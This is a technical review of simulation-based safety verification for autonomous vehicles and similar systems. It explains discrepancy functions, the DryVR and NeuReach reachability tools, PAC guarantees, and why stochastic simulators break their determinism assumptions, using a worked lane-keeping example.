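# Deterministic and stochastic simulators in the safety verification of autonomous systems

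## What simulation-based verification asks of a simulator

Simulation-based verification methods use runs of a computer simulation to prove that a system stays safe. Researchers have applied them to engine controllers, satellites and the emergency braking of cars. The proof is about the simulated system, and it applies to the real one only as far as the simulation resembles it. Many of the methods also require that the same starting conditions always produce the same run. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, call this an essential but often unstated premise of simulation-based testing.

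### The closed loop

An autonomous vehicle and its surroundings form a feedback loop. Sensors such as cameras and lidar (which measures distances with laser light) take readings of the scene, and a perception module turns these into quantities needed for driving, such as the distance to the car ahead. A controller turns those quantities into steering, throttle and brake commands. These move the vehicle, which changes the next sensor readings. A driving simulator simulates this loop in small time steps, often 0.05 seconds long.

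Real driving software divides the work more finely. Apollo, the open-source driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, has separate modules for localization, perception, prediction of other road users' movements, planning and control, as Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DeFT*, describe. Other designs have fewer parts, and a single neural network maps the camera image straight to a command. For that case Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, write the whole loop in one line:

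s[t+1] = f(s[t], C(P(s[t])))

Here s is the state, P is the camera, C is the controller and f is the motion of the vehicle. Because these functions are nested, an error in P at one step changes the command, then the position, and then the next image.

The state is the list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as positions and speeds. A run, or trajectory, is the sequence of states from one execution of the simulator. The initial set contains every state in which the system may start, and the unsafe set contains every state it must never enter. The reachable set at a given time contains every state the system can be in at that time after starting in the initial set. A reachtube consists of the reachable sets over a whole time interval, or of a set that contains them. Verification checks whether the reachtube touches the unsafe set.

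Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017), in *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, apply this to three cars following one another in a single lane when the first one brakes. The initial set is a range of starting speeds and gaps, and the unsafe set contains every state in which two of the cars are less than 2 metres apart. If the reachtubes of the cars' positions stay at least 2 metres apart until all the cars have stopped, then no start in those ranges leads to a collision, including the infinitely many starts that nobody simulated.

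Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, recall that computing reachable sets exactly is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm settles every case, for all but the simplest systems that mix continuous motion with switches between modes. Tools therefore compute a larger set that certainly contains the reachable set. If this larger set does not overlap the unsafe set, the system is safe. If it does, the system may still be safe, because the overlap may result only from the enlargement. In an insulin-pump example from the same survey, the analysis proved that one pump setting keeps a patient's blood glucose below 260 mg/dl for 24 hours, but it could not establish the bound for another setting. The second setting may still satisfy the bound, so a verification report should distinguish "unknown" from "unsafe".

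### Testing, and the missing equations

A tester runs the system from selected or random starting states and looks for failures. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, sort this work into three tasks: finding any disturbance that makes the system fail, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. One crash proves that the simulated system can fail, but even a thousand runs without a crash don't prove that it can't.

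The rarer a bad behaviour is, the more likely random simulation is to miss it. Chen and Sankaranarayanan describe a small system with three state variables and four modes, in which only 6 of 5,000 runs from random starts reached one particular mode. They also mention more realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations missed a safety violation that a more exhaustive method finds quite easily.

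Exhaustive methods traditionally start from equations. According to Chen and Sankaranarayanan, they can handle more than a billion state variables when the equations are linear, but only tens when they are nonlinear. For a car, there may be no usable equations. Fan, Qi and colleagues (2017), in *DRYVR*, point out that industrial "models" are usually a mixture of simulation code, differential equations, block diagrams and hand-made look-up tables. In an emergency braking system, an analyst can read the code that decides when to brake, but the model of the vehicle's motion has hundreds of parameters, and the analyst can do little with it except run it. Engineers call the readable part a white box and the part they can only run a black box.

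The camera is even harder to model, because no equation maps the position of a car to the pixels of an image. One remedy is to train a neural network to generate the image for each state, then verify the loop with this network in place of the camera. Geng and colleagues train a network that generates exactly one image per state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) adds a few inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, so that one state can give many images. On a braking benchmark with colour images, which nobody had verified before, its procedure reached a verdict for over 80% of the state space. This is progress, though on a small problem, and the result holds for a real car only to the extent that the network generates the images the car's camera would record.

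When a system's equations are missing, a verifier can instead start a simulator in a state and record what happens. A single run gives only one point of each reachable set, so a proof also needs a guarantee that runs from nearby states cannot differ much. This guarantee usually comes from a discrepancy function, a bound on the distance between two runs that shrinks to zero as their starting states get closer. Such a function makes sense only if each starting state has exactly one run.

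### Deterministic and stochastic simulators

A simulator here is a program that takes a starting state, and possibly a random seed, and returns the later states of the system. A deterministic simulator always returns the same run for the same starting state and inputs. Runs of a stochastic simulator can differ even when they begin from the same state, whether by design or by accident.

Some verification papers explicitly require simulators to be deterministic. In *DRYVR*, Fan and colleagues define a set of runs as deterministic if any two runs with the same initial state and the same mode agree for as long as both last, and they define a simulator only for such a set. In *Finding Unknown Unknowns using Cyber-Physical System Simulators*, Wehbe and Bak (2025) search for rare behaviours with a method that does not need access to the simulator's code, but they require the simulator to be a deterministic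 function of its inputs. They name CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, as an example of the large, mostly opaque programs that engineers use. Users have to check separately whether CARLA meets the requirement.

Determinism and accuracy are different properties. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) defines variance as the spread between repeated runs, tolerance as the largest variance a user will accept, and accuracy as the distance between the average result and the true value. A deterministic simulator has zero variance, but its results can still be off by the same amount, such as two metres, in every run.

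Some of the variation in simulators is deliberate. Osikowicz and colleagues give two examples: a virtual lidar that occasionally drops weak measurement points, as a real one does, and background drivers who choose their actions at random from a distribution fitted to real traffic. A well-made simulator draws all such randomness from a seed, the number that starts its random-number generator, so the same state and seed always produce the same run. This is a great help in debugging but of limited use for verification, because a proof with the seed fixed at 7 covers only one sequence of dropped points and driver decisions.

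Other variation is an accident of how computers execute programs. Many driving simulators run on game engines, whose makers care more about smooth pictures than about exact repetition. Chance and colleagues list several causes:

- The operating system may execute parallel tasks in a different order each time.
- A graphics processor splits a calculation over many cores, and nothing fixes the order in which they finish.
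- Some engines take the time they needed to draw the last frame as the next time step of the physics, so a busy computer computes a different motion.

Rounding is a less certain cause of variation. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) includes floating-point operations among the sources of variation, whereas Chance and colleagues call it a misconception to blame rounding by itself. The two positions are largely compatible. The same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding errors in the same order, so the errors repeat exactly. If parallel tasks change the order of the additions, the rounding changes too, and the loop can amplify the difference.

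Accidental variation can also arise when deterministic parts interact. Huai and colleagues found that the planning modules of Apollo and of Autoware, another open-source driving system, always give the same output for the same input. But the modules run in parallel and exchange messages, so the planner may work with a slightly older message in one simulation than in the next. In one of their scenarios, the car sometimes cut in front of a waiting vehicle and hit it, and sometimes stopped behind it. How often this variation occurs depends on the simulator. Osikowicz and colleagues saw verdicts change between repetitions in 43.6% of their CARLA scenarios, but in only 3 in 1,000 for MetaDrive, a lighter simulator. Fixing the seed does not remove this variation, because it does not come from a random-number generator.

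Lack of knowledge is different from random variation. Wind gusts vary from one drive to the next, while the friction of a particular road on a particular morning has one value that nobody has measured. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan (2019) note that engineers typically keep the model of the physical system deterministic and put the uncertainty into its inputs, either as a free choice within limits or as a random choice. Verification researchers call the free choice "nondeterministic", meaning that any value within the limits may occur and none has a probability. Software testers use the same word when repeated runs give different results. "Stochastic" is also used inconsistently. Akinwande and colleagues call their image model stochastic, but their verifier covers every lighting value in a range and assigns no probabilities.

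The same uncertain quantity can be treated as a range of possible values or given a probability distribution. In their braking study, Fan, Qi and Mitra let the reaction time of the following car range from 0.7 to 2.4 seconds and the starting gap from 40 to 50 metres. They divided both ranges into small intervals and computed the worst collision speed for each combination, without using probabilities. They then used distributions for reaction times and gaps to weight these speeds by how often each combination occurs, which gave an expected worst-case collision speed of 2.86 metres per second. A risk assessment can use this expected value, but unlike the individual worst-case speeds, it would be wrong if the distributions were wrong.

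### Three kinds of guarantee

The strongest result is a guarantee that no run from the initial set enters the unsafe set. If the simulator is deterministic, the guarantee covers one run for each starting state and input. If some inputs are unknown within limits, it covers every combination of their possible values. In the work of Akinwande and colleagues, for example, a verified system is safe under every environmental condition in the stated range. This kind of guarantee does not require probabilities, but someone has to state the limits and defend them.

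A guarantee for a given share of runs, such as "at least 99% of runs stay out of the unsafe set", is weaker. It requires a probability distribution over the disturbances and is only as good as that distribution. The matching object is a probabilistic reachable set, which contains either the state at each moment or the whole run with at least a stated probability. The choice matters because different runs may leave the set at different times. A set can therefore contain the car at each moment with 99% probability while far more than 1% of runs leave it at some moment.

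Often the distribution is unknown, and an analyst has only a finite number of runs drawn from it. The analyst can still use these runs to give a guarantee with a stated confidence. The standard form is the "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, under which the error probability is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ over the sampled data. Here ε applies to future cases, and δ bounds the chance that the sample was misleading. Guarantees of this kind are also used with deterministic simulators. The DryVR tool learns its discrepancy function from a few dozen runs, so there is a small chance that the bound used in its proofs is wrong for some initial states.

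A guarantee from samples does not necessarily cover every run. *Conformal prediction*, for example, ranks errors on held-out data to find a bound that a new error exceeds with at most a chosen probability. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a conformal set contains a future run with the promised probability but need not be close to the full reachable set. The rare runs outside the conformal set may end far from it, and they may be the ones in which the system hits something.

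### A lane-keeping car

The following car is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Its state is a single number, the lateral offset e, in metres from the centre of the lane. At step k the perception module reports e[k] + v[k], where v is the perception error. The controller steers back by a fifth of the reported offset, and a disturbance d, from wind or an uneven road, pushes the vehicle sideways. Together this gives

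e[k+1] = 0.8 e[k] − 0.2 v[k] + d[k]

The perception error v and the vehicle disturbance d are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations of 0.3 m and 0.08 m, respectively. They are independent of each other and from one step to the next. The controller passes on a fifth of the perception error, which reduces its standard deviation to 0.06 m. Since the variances of independent errors add, the combined noise per step has a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The car leaves its lane when the offset exceeds 0.85 m on either side, so those offsets make up the unsafe set.

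A simulator for this car takes a starting offset and a seed, draws v and d at every step, and returns the sequence of offsets. It is deliberately stochastic, but fixing both v and d at zero makes it deterministic, and the offset then shrinks by a fifth at every step.

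## How verification methods use a deterministic simulator

With the lane-keeping car's noise switched off, one run can be enough to show that infinitely many are safe. Two cars that start at offsets x1 and x2 are at 0.8^k x1 and 0.8^k x2 after k steps, so the gap between them is 0.8^k |x1 − x2|. Suppose the car may start anywhere within half a metre of the lane centre. The run that starts at the centre stays there, and every other run is within 0.5 × 0.8^k metres of it after k steps, so no run reaches the limit of 0.85 m. The gap formula follows directly from this car's equation, but for other systems a discrepancy function is used to bound the gap.

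### Discrepancy functions

Fan and Mitra (2015), in *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, write ξ(x, t) for the state that a system reaches at time t after starting in x. They call a continuous function β a discrepancy function if it meets two conditions:

1. For any starting states x and x′ and any time t, the distance between ξ(x, t) and ξ(x′, t) is at most β(x, x′, t).
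2. At any fixed time t, β(x, x′, t) shrinks to zero as x′ approaches x.

The second condition allows runs to drift apart over time, as long as starting them closer together keeps them closer at any given time.

Writing ξ(x, t) for a single state already assumes determinism, and the two conditions also imply it. If two runs start from the same state x, then β(x, x, t) is zero by the second condition, so the distance between the runs is always zero by the first. A simulator that can return two different runs from the same state therefore has no discrepancy function.

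For many systems a crude discrepancy function is easy to find. If the rates of change at two states never differ by more than L times the distance between the states (L is then a Lipschitz constant), the function |x − x′| exp(Lt) meets both conditions. But this function grows exponentially even when the runs converge. In a continuous-time version of the lane-keeping car, the true gap shrinks to about a tenth of its initial size in the time of ten steps, while the bound grows ninefold. Fan and Mitra compute a sharper bound piece by piece along a simulated run. Their method requires the system's equations, because it uses their derivatives to estimate how fast neighbouring runs converge or separate.

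### From one run to a proof

Given a discrepancy function, the verification algorithm is a loop:

1. Cover the initial set with balls and simulate one run from the centre of each.
2. Enlarge each run into a tube. At every time, add all states within the largest value that β takes between the centre and any other state in the ball.
3. Check the tube. If it misses the unsafe set, the ball is finished. If a whole section of the tube lies inside the unsafe set, report "unsafe".
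4. Otherwise, cover the ball with smaller ones of half the radius, simulate more precisely, and repeat.

The lane-keeping car illustrates the last step if the only bound available is a looser one, 2 × 0.8^k |x1 − x2|. The first tube, around the run from the lane centre, has a radius of 1 m at the start. It lies only partly within the unsafe offsets beyond 0.85 m, so the result is inconclusive. The verifier then simulates from −0.25 m and 0.25 m, each covering a ball of radius 0.25 m. The new tubes reach at most 0.75 m from the lane centre, which proves the car safe.

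Fan and Mitra state that this algorithm is sound and relatively complete. Soundness means that a "safe" verdict is always right and an "unsafe" verdict is given only if at least one run enters the unsafe set. It depends on the first condition, which makes each tube wide enough. Relative completeness means that the algorithm stops with the right answer whenever some run is unsafe or the system is safe with a margin. It depends on the second condition, under which smaller balls give tubes as thin as the proof requires. If the reachable set just touches the edge of the unsafe set, the algorithm may keep splitting forever.

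### DryVR: learning the bound from runs

In *DRYVR*, Fan and colleagues keep this loop but learn the discrepancy function from simulations. The user supplies a readable graph of the allowed manoeuvres, with time windows for switching between them, and a black-box simulator for the motion within each mode, such as cruising or changing lane. The paper defines a simulator as a function that takes a mode, a starting state and a list of times, and returns the states at those times on a run from that start. Since the runs must be deterministic, repeating a simulation with the same inputs gives no new information.

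The tool looks for a bound of the form

|τ1(t) − τ2(t)| ≤ |x1 − x2| K exp(γt)

where τ1 and τ2 are runs in the same mode that start in x1 and x2. The constant γ is the rate at which runs separate, or converge if it is negative. Dividing by the starting distance and taking logarithms gives

ln( |τ1(t) − τ2(t)| / |x1 − x2| ) ≤ γt + ln K

The right-hand side is a straight line in t. Each pair of runs gives one point for every recorded time, and the tool must find a line that passes on or above all the points. This is a linear program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly, with only two unknowns, γ and ln K. To keep the tube thin, the tool picks the valid line with the smallest γT + ln K, where T is the duration. For the noise-free lane-keeping car, all the points lie on one line, with K = 1 and γ = ln 0.8, or about −0.22 per step.

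Determinism matters when dividing the later distance between two runs by the distance between their starting states. As the starting states move closer together, this ratio stays bounded only if the later distance shrinks in proportion, and random differences between runs do not.

#### How many samples

Fan and colleagues derive the number of samples with a short argument. Suppose the fitted line is wrong for more than a share ε of all possible points. An independent sample misses this share with probability below 1 − ε, so k samples all miss it with probability at most (1 − ε)^k, which is at most exp(−εk). To keep this below δ, the tool needs

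k ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ)

With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 300 samples. The line is then correct for at least 99% of points, with 95% confidence.

The argument wrongly treats the faulty line as fixed in advance. The program uses the samples to choose the line, and adjusting its two constants can make a faulty line consistent with the samples. Scenario optimisation, the theory of optimising under randomly sampled constraints, has an exact formula for such programs. By this formula, the chance of an error above 1% is up to 20% with 300 samples, and reducing that chance to 5% takes 473 samples.

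This correction is small compared with what happens in practice. Fan and colleagues report that 10 to 20 runs are enough for learning, each with 100 to 10,000 time points. Twenty runs form 190 pairs, which give 19,000 points even at 100 time points each, far more than 300. But the points are not independent, because each run belongs to 19 pairs and contributes all its time points to each. If the 20 starting states miss a region where runs separate quickly, all 19,000 points miss it too. For the formula to apply as written, an analyst would have to simulate two new runs for every point, or 600 runs for 300 points.

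Fan and colleagues' tests on fresh data are better evidence. For each mode, they simulated 1,000 new runs and checked the learned bound for every pair of runs at every time point. The bound was correct for 96% of the points with more than 10 training runs, and for over 99.9% with more than 20. These are percentages of points, so the exceptions could be concentrated in a few runs with unusual starting states.

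#### What the soundness theorem requires

DryVR's soundness theorem requires more than any of these percentages establishes. It assumes that every learned function is a discrepancy function for its mode, for all pairs of runs and all times. *Road to safe autonomy* attaches the same condition to the tool's guarantee. A bound that is correct for 99.9% of points does not meet this condition. The result is best read as a proof with one statistical premise, which a verification report should state next to the verdict.

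The premise also covers more than one learned function. DryVR works through the graph of manoeuvres in order. The part of the tube where a switch may happen becomes the initial set for the next mode, and the tool learns a new bound there. One benchmark, in which car A overtakes car B, has a graph with 12 vertices and so needs at least 12 learned bounds. If each of 12 bounds may fail with probability 0.05, the chance that at least one fails could be as high as 60%. Dividing δ by 12 lowers that limit to 5%, but increases the number of samples the original formula requires per bound from 300 to 549.

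In that benchmark, A pulls out, speeds up, brakes and returns to its lane, and it gives up the manoeuvre if B accelerates early. Fan and colleagues let A start at positions from −1 to 1 along the road and B at positions from 14 to 16. After four rounds of refinement, the tool returned "safe" for a horizon of 50 time units, in 208 seconds on a laptop. When B started at positions from 4 to 6.5, the tool returned "unsafe" after 153 seconds. The refinements split either the initial set or the time windows for switching.

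### NeuReach: learning the reachable set itself

DryVR starts again for every new initial set. Sun and Mitra (2022), in *NeuReach*, instead train a neural network once as a reachability model, a function that takes an initial set and a time and returns an estimated reachable set. The network works for any initial set in a given family, such as all balls with a centre and radius in certain ranges. For their model of a quadrotor drone, it estimates a reachable set in about 0.3 milliseconds, fast enough to use while a vehicle is moving. Sun and Mitra state that NeuReach "works with deterministic dynamical systems".

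The estimated set is an ellipsoid, and its centre comes from a single simulated run. For an initial set X0, the tool takes the average starting state c, simulates from it, and places the centre of the ellipsoid at ξ(c, t). The network supplies only the shape, as a matrix C that depends on X0 and t. To test whether the run from another start x0 lies inside at time t, one computes

g = |C(X0, t) · (ξ(x0, t) − ξ(c, t))|

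and the state is inside exactly when g ≤ 1. If the simulator returned a different run from c each time, the ellipsoid would have no fixed centre.

Training has to make the ellipsoid large enough to contain the sampled states but small enough to be useful for proving safety. The first part of the loss function is max(0, (g − 1)/α + 1), averaged over the training samples, with α = 0.001 by default. This term is zero for states safely inside the ellipsoid, reaches 1 at the surface, and rises steeply beyond it. The second part is −λ log det(CᵀC), which grows with the volume of the ellipsoid. A larger λ makes the sets smaller and the errors more frequent. Sun and Mitra used λ = 0.03 for all their benchmarks.

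#### The theorem and its average

The error of a learned reachability function is the probability that a state falls outside its ellipsoid when the initial set, the time and the starting state are all random. The user chooses the three distributions. Sun and Mitra prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−2Nε²) over N independent training samples,

error ≤ average training loss + (12/α) L √(p/N) + ε

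where the loss counts at most 1 per sample, p is the number of weights in the network, and L measures how strongly g reacts to a change in those weights.

With the default settings, this inequality is almost uninformative. One layer of the network alone has 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights, and the default training set has 100,000 samples, so the middle term is more than 2,400 times L. Since no probability exceeds 1, the bound rules nothing out unless L is below about 0.0004. If L were 1, bringing the term down to 1 would take about 590 billion samples. Sun and Mitra offer the theorem as a justification of their design, and it does show that more data eventually helps, but it doesn't certify a particular trained network.

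The samples are not independent either. By default, the tool draws 100 initial sets, simulates 10 runs from each and picks 100 time points on each run, so the 100,000 samples come from only 1,000 runs. As in DryVR, a gap in the coverage of starting states affects many samples at once.

The error is an average over initial sets, among other things, so even when it is small and well measured, the function may work for nearly all initial sets and fail badly for the one that matters. Someone who needs a guarantee for a particular initial set has to test that set separately.

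Determinism also lets Sun and Mitra draw starting states only from the boundary of each initial set. For systems described by ordinary differential equations, runs cannot cross, so the runs from the boundary enclose all the others. This may not hold when the analyst looks at only some of the state variables. A run from the interior can then extend beyond the runs from the boundary, just as the top of a dome rises above its rim when seen from the side.

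#### The F-16 and a comparison with DryVR

The most demanding test was a simulated F-16 fighter with a system that automatically keeps it from hitting the ground. Sun and Mitra varied the initial values of up to six of the model's 16 state variables and estimated the reachable airspeeds and altitudes over 20 seconds. The tube they show stays above the ground throughout, and they believe that nobody had verified any scenario from this benchmark before.

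Across ten random initial sets with 100 test runs each, 2.5% of the F-16 states lay outside the estimated sets. A run has 600 time steps, so every run could be outside for 15 steps, or one run in 40 could be outside the whole time. The method does not limit how far outside a state can be. "Verified" therefore means less here than in Fan and Mitra's work, where a "safe" verdict rules out any unsafe run.

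Sun and Mitra also trained DryVR's bound on the same data. The table gives the volume of the estimated sets, summed over time, and the share of test states outside them.

| System | NeuReach volume | NeuReach error | DryVR volume | DryVR error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 17.9 | 0.1% | 38.3 | 0.3% |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 39.2 | 0.1% | 76.4 | 0.2% |
| Quadrotor with neural controller | 373.9 | 1.9% | 1,025,146.2 | 2.1% |
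| F-16, ball-shaped initial sets | 28,153.7 | 0.4% | 62,651.5 | 0.4% |

Ellipsoids can be narrow in one direction and wide in another, whereas DryVR's balls must be as wide in every direction as the worst one requires. The comparison puts DryVR at somewhat of a disadvantage, because it had to reuse one learned bound for all initial sets, although it normally learns a new one for each.

### Later tools that keep the assumption

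Sun and Mitra list determinism among the limitations of their tool and say it may be too restrictive for autonomous systems with complex perception and vehicle models. Several later methods still assume determinism.

*Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026), a Python tool for scenarios with several cars or drones, can compute its tubes with either DryVR or NeuReach. It defines each vehicle's motion as a function that returns a single state. Uncertainty enters through the sensors, which return every observation within a noise limit, and a vehicle may change mode if any of these observations permits it. In a scenario with three cars, an error of up to 0.5 m in the perceived positions enlarged the region in which one car might change lanes and widened that car's tube. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their sensor model does not fully capture the state-dependent errors of learned perception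 or the effects of lighting and weather.

Noisy steering is harder to model this way. A controller that reacts to a noisy measurement at every step, like the lane-keeping car's, would need a mode change at every step. Li and colleagues tried this formulation without noise, for a controller that ran 100 times a second. After one second, the reachable set was 105 times the size of the initial set. With the same controller inside the simulator, the factor was only 1.21.

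A variation on this experiment shows that determinism alone does not guarantee a good discrepancy function. When Li and colleagues rounded the controller's output to steps of 0.05, the factor rose from 1.21 to 3.46. The system was still deterministic, but two almost identical states on either side of a rounding threshold now received different commands. No K is then large enough for every pair of runs, because the starting distance can be arbitrarily small while the later distance cannot. A bound learned from a finite sample does not reveal this problem. Driving software contains many such thresholds, for example in the decision to brake, so an analyst should look for them even after confirming that a simulator repeats its runs exactly.

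*Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal, 2024) presents a method for computing the states from which a vehicle will hit an obstacle whatever its controller does. The method runs a simulator for a very short time step, divides the change in state by the length of the step to estimate the rate of change, and repeats this for many control inputs. It then uses the results in a standard equation for the worst outcome under the best control. The method assumes one rate of change for each state and input. In the paper's bicycle example the time step is 0.001 seconds, so dividing by it would multiply any random difference between two simulator calls by 1,000.

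Because neural networks approximate parts of this calculation, Chilakamarri and colleagues then check the result with conformal prediction on simulated runs and enlarge the unsafe region accordingly. For a car whose wheels can slip, the method had to mark 4.33% of the state space as unsafe to keep the violation probability outside that region below 0.1%. A method that first learns a model of the car marked 5.56%. For a four-legged robot, the figures were 8.36% and 17.50%. For the robot, the method compresses the joint positions, joint velocities and other fast-changing quantities into two numbers. Different full states can then share one compressed state but lead to different next states, so the compressed state may not evolve deterministically even if the simulator is deterministic.

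Geng and colleagues deliberately made their image generator deterministic. Earlier image-generating networks took a random input in addition to the state. This random input had no physical meaning, but a verifier still had to cover its whole range. Removing it narrowed the bounds on the safety margin by factors of 1.9 to 69 across four benchmarks, one of them a braking system with images from CARLA. The generated images also matched the recorded ones more closely. But the proof then leaves out real variation too, such as changes in lighting.

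They also improve the splitting step. If a region of starting states is inconclusive because it contains both safe and unsafe states, their method cuts across the estimated border between the two. If it is inconclusive because the tube is too loose, the method cuts along the state variable that most changes the controller's actions. On a pole-balancing task with four state variables, this left 8.18% of the initial set undecided within the time limit, compared with 21.88% when the verifier halved every dimension.

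### Methods that drop it

Other recent methods are designed to allow for randomness. *pacSTL* (2025) defines the reachable set over random starting states and random disturbances, so the same starting state can lead to different runs, and obtains PAC guarantees from independent samples. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) fits a simple model to measured runs and calibrates its prediction error on data, so no limit on the noise has to be known beforehand. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis via Diffusion Models with PAC Guarantees* (2026) extends such guarantees to systems with more state variables than grid-based methods can handle. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares three common ways of obtaining these guarantees and establishes a formal connection between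 them. None of these methods needs a discrepancy function, but their guarantees are probabilistic.

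## What fails when the simulator is stochastic

With the noise switched back on, the lane-keeping car never settles. At every step the controller removes a fifth of the offset, and the noise adds a new error with a standard deviation of 0.1 m. The two effects balance when the offset's variance V satisfies V = 0.64V + 0.01, so its standard deviation is 0.167 m. The gap between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.167 = 0.236 m, even if both runs began in the same state. Most of the failures below come from this gap. Calculations without a citation are original, and most of them use this invented car.

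### No discrepancy function exists

The two conditions on a discrepancy function rule out simulators that can produce different runs from the same starting state. *Proving Abstractions of Dynamical Systems through Numerical Simulations*, a 2014 paper, allows any function of two states that is zero only when the states are identical, but requires the bound on this function to go to zero as the starting states approach each other. Two runs that start from the same state and then separate violate this requirement, whichever function is used to measure distance.

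Pham, Tabareau and Slotine (2007), in *A Contraction Theory Approach to Stochastic Incremental Stability*, worked out what remains of the bound. They take a system whose runs would converge at a rate of at least λ without noise, and add noise whose intensity never exceeds C. For two runs a and b with independent noise, they prove that

E|a(t) − b(t)|² ≤ C/λ + E|a(0) − b(0)|² exp(−2λt)

where E is the average over the noise and the starting states. The last term comes from the starting gap and dies away, as in a deterministic system. The term C/λ stays however close together the runs start. For a continuous-time car with the same decay and spread as the lane-keeping car, C/λ is 0.0556 m², which is the square of 0.236 m.

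If both runs of this car receive the same noise, the noise cancels and the gap is again 0.8^k |x1 − x2|. *Incremental Nonlinear Stability Analysis of Stochastic Systems Perturbed by Lévy Noise* (2021) treats runs with different noise as runs of two distinct systems. Fixing the seed removes the problem only because it selects one of these systems.

DryVR learns its constant K from the ratio of the later gap to the starting gap, and the problem appears in this ratio. The table gives the ratio for the lane-keeping car after 20 steps, using the root-mean-square gap as the typical gap.

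| Starting gap | Gap without noise | Typical gap with noise | Ratio with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.0058 m | 0.236 m | 0.47 |
| 0.1 m | 0.0012 m | 0.236 m | 2.4 |
| 0.01 m | 0.00012 m | 0.236 m | 24 |
| 0.001 m | 0.000012 m | 0.236 m | 236 |

The ratio is 0.0115 in every row without noise, but with noise it grows tenfold whenever the starting gap shrinks tenfold, so K has no upper limit.

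More data therefore makes the fit worse. If an analyst draws 20 random starts from an initial set one metre wide, the closest two are 2.5 mm apart on average, and a gap of that size typically gives a ratio of about 94. With 200 starts, the average smallest gap falls to 0.025 mm and the ratio rises to about 9,400. A K that keeps rising as runs are added is a warning sign of noise but not proof of it, because a sharp threshold in deterministic driving software has the same effect.

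### Splitting the initial set stops helping

For the noise-free car, splitting the initial set into balls of half the radius halves the width of the tubes. With noise, if a tool learns a new K for each smaller ball, K roughly doubles each time the radius halves, so the tubes stay as wide as before.

Suppose the verifier simulates one run from the lane centre and builds a tube around it that, at a given late step, contains another run from the same start with 99% probability. The tube needs a radius of 0.61 m. At about one step in seven, the simulated run is more than 0.24 m from the lane centre, so the tube crosses the 0.85 m limit. The verifier gets an inconclusive result, splits the initial set, simulates again and gets another inconclusive result. This can go on forever, although the car is almost never near the limit.

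What is lost here is the relative completeness of Fan and Mitra's algorithm, which depends on smaller balls giving thinner tubes.

Verification can still be sound if the noise is bounded. Suppose the combined noise in the lane-keeping car never exceeds 0.05 m per step. Two runs are then at most 0.8^k |x1 − x2| + 0.5 metres apart after k steps. This bound still gives tubes that contain every run, although the constant 0.5 means it isn't a discrepancy function. No run from the lane centre goes beyond 0.25 m, so a tube around it reaches at most 0.75 m, plus a little for the size of the ball, and the car is provably safe. If the lane limit were 0.7 m, these tubes could not be used to prove safety, however small the balls. The original car's noise is normally distributed and therefore unbounded, so no constant is large enough.

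### The failure can be silent

DryVR's fitting step produces a bound even when no valid bound exists. Fan and colleagues assume in their sampling argument that some straight line lies on or above all possible points. With noise there is no such line, but the program fits only a finite number of points, and a high enough line lies above any finite number. Two runs from exactly the same start would expose the problem by making the program divide by zero, but random draws from a continuous range practically never produce such a pair.

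If the training runs start far apart, K can look reasonable. Suppose three 20-step training runs of the lane-keeping car start at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 m. A bound with K = 1.5 and γ = 0 usually fits, because it fails only if two neighbouring runs drift more than 0.75 m apart. If the verifier then covers the initial set with balls of radius 0.05 m, this bound gives each ball a tube of radius 0.075 m. After 20 steps, about 75% of the states on other runs from the same ball lie outside its tube.

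A test on fresh random starts would catch this error, because many pairs in a one-metre interval start close together. Close pairs are rare when there are more state variables. Six independent copies of the offset equation, each starting within half a metre of zero, can stand in for a vehicle with six state variables. The closest two of 20 random starts are then typically a third of a metre apart, and a flat bound with K of about 3 fits the training runs. The bound also holds for over 99.9% of points on pairs of fresh runs, the same figure as in DryVR's own tests. But for a ball of radius 0.05 m, it gives a tube of radius 0.15 m, and after 20 steps about 99.9% of the states lie outside that tube.

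Both percentages are correct. Most pairs in the test start far apart, so the noise is small compared with their starting gap, but the tube relies on the bound for pairs that start close together.

DryVR learns a new bound for every new initial set. This gives some protection, because a user can see K rise from one split to the next. The danger is greater when a tool applies one bound to sets of very different sizes, or learns a bound on the whole initial set and then covers that set with many small balls. Sun and Mitra's comparison with DryVR reused one bound, which was harmless only because their simulators were deterministic.

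### NeuReach's centre becomes random

NeuReach centres its estimated reachable set on a simulated run. With a stochastic simulator, that run differs each time, so repeating the estimate gives a different set.

For the lane-keeping car, the set at each step is an interval. If training produces an interval that contains 99% of states at a late step, averaged over all central runs, it has to extend 0.61 m to each side to cover the noise of both the central run and the run being tested. An interval around the lane centre would need to extend only 0.43 m to each side.

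The 99% coverage is also an average over random draws of the central run. If the central run is at 0.33 m, two standard deviations from the mean, the interval reaches from −0.27 to 0.94 m and misses 5% of states rather than 1%. It also crosses the lane limit, so the analyst cannot call the car safe. With a central run at zero, the same trained network gives an interval well inside the lane.

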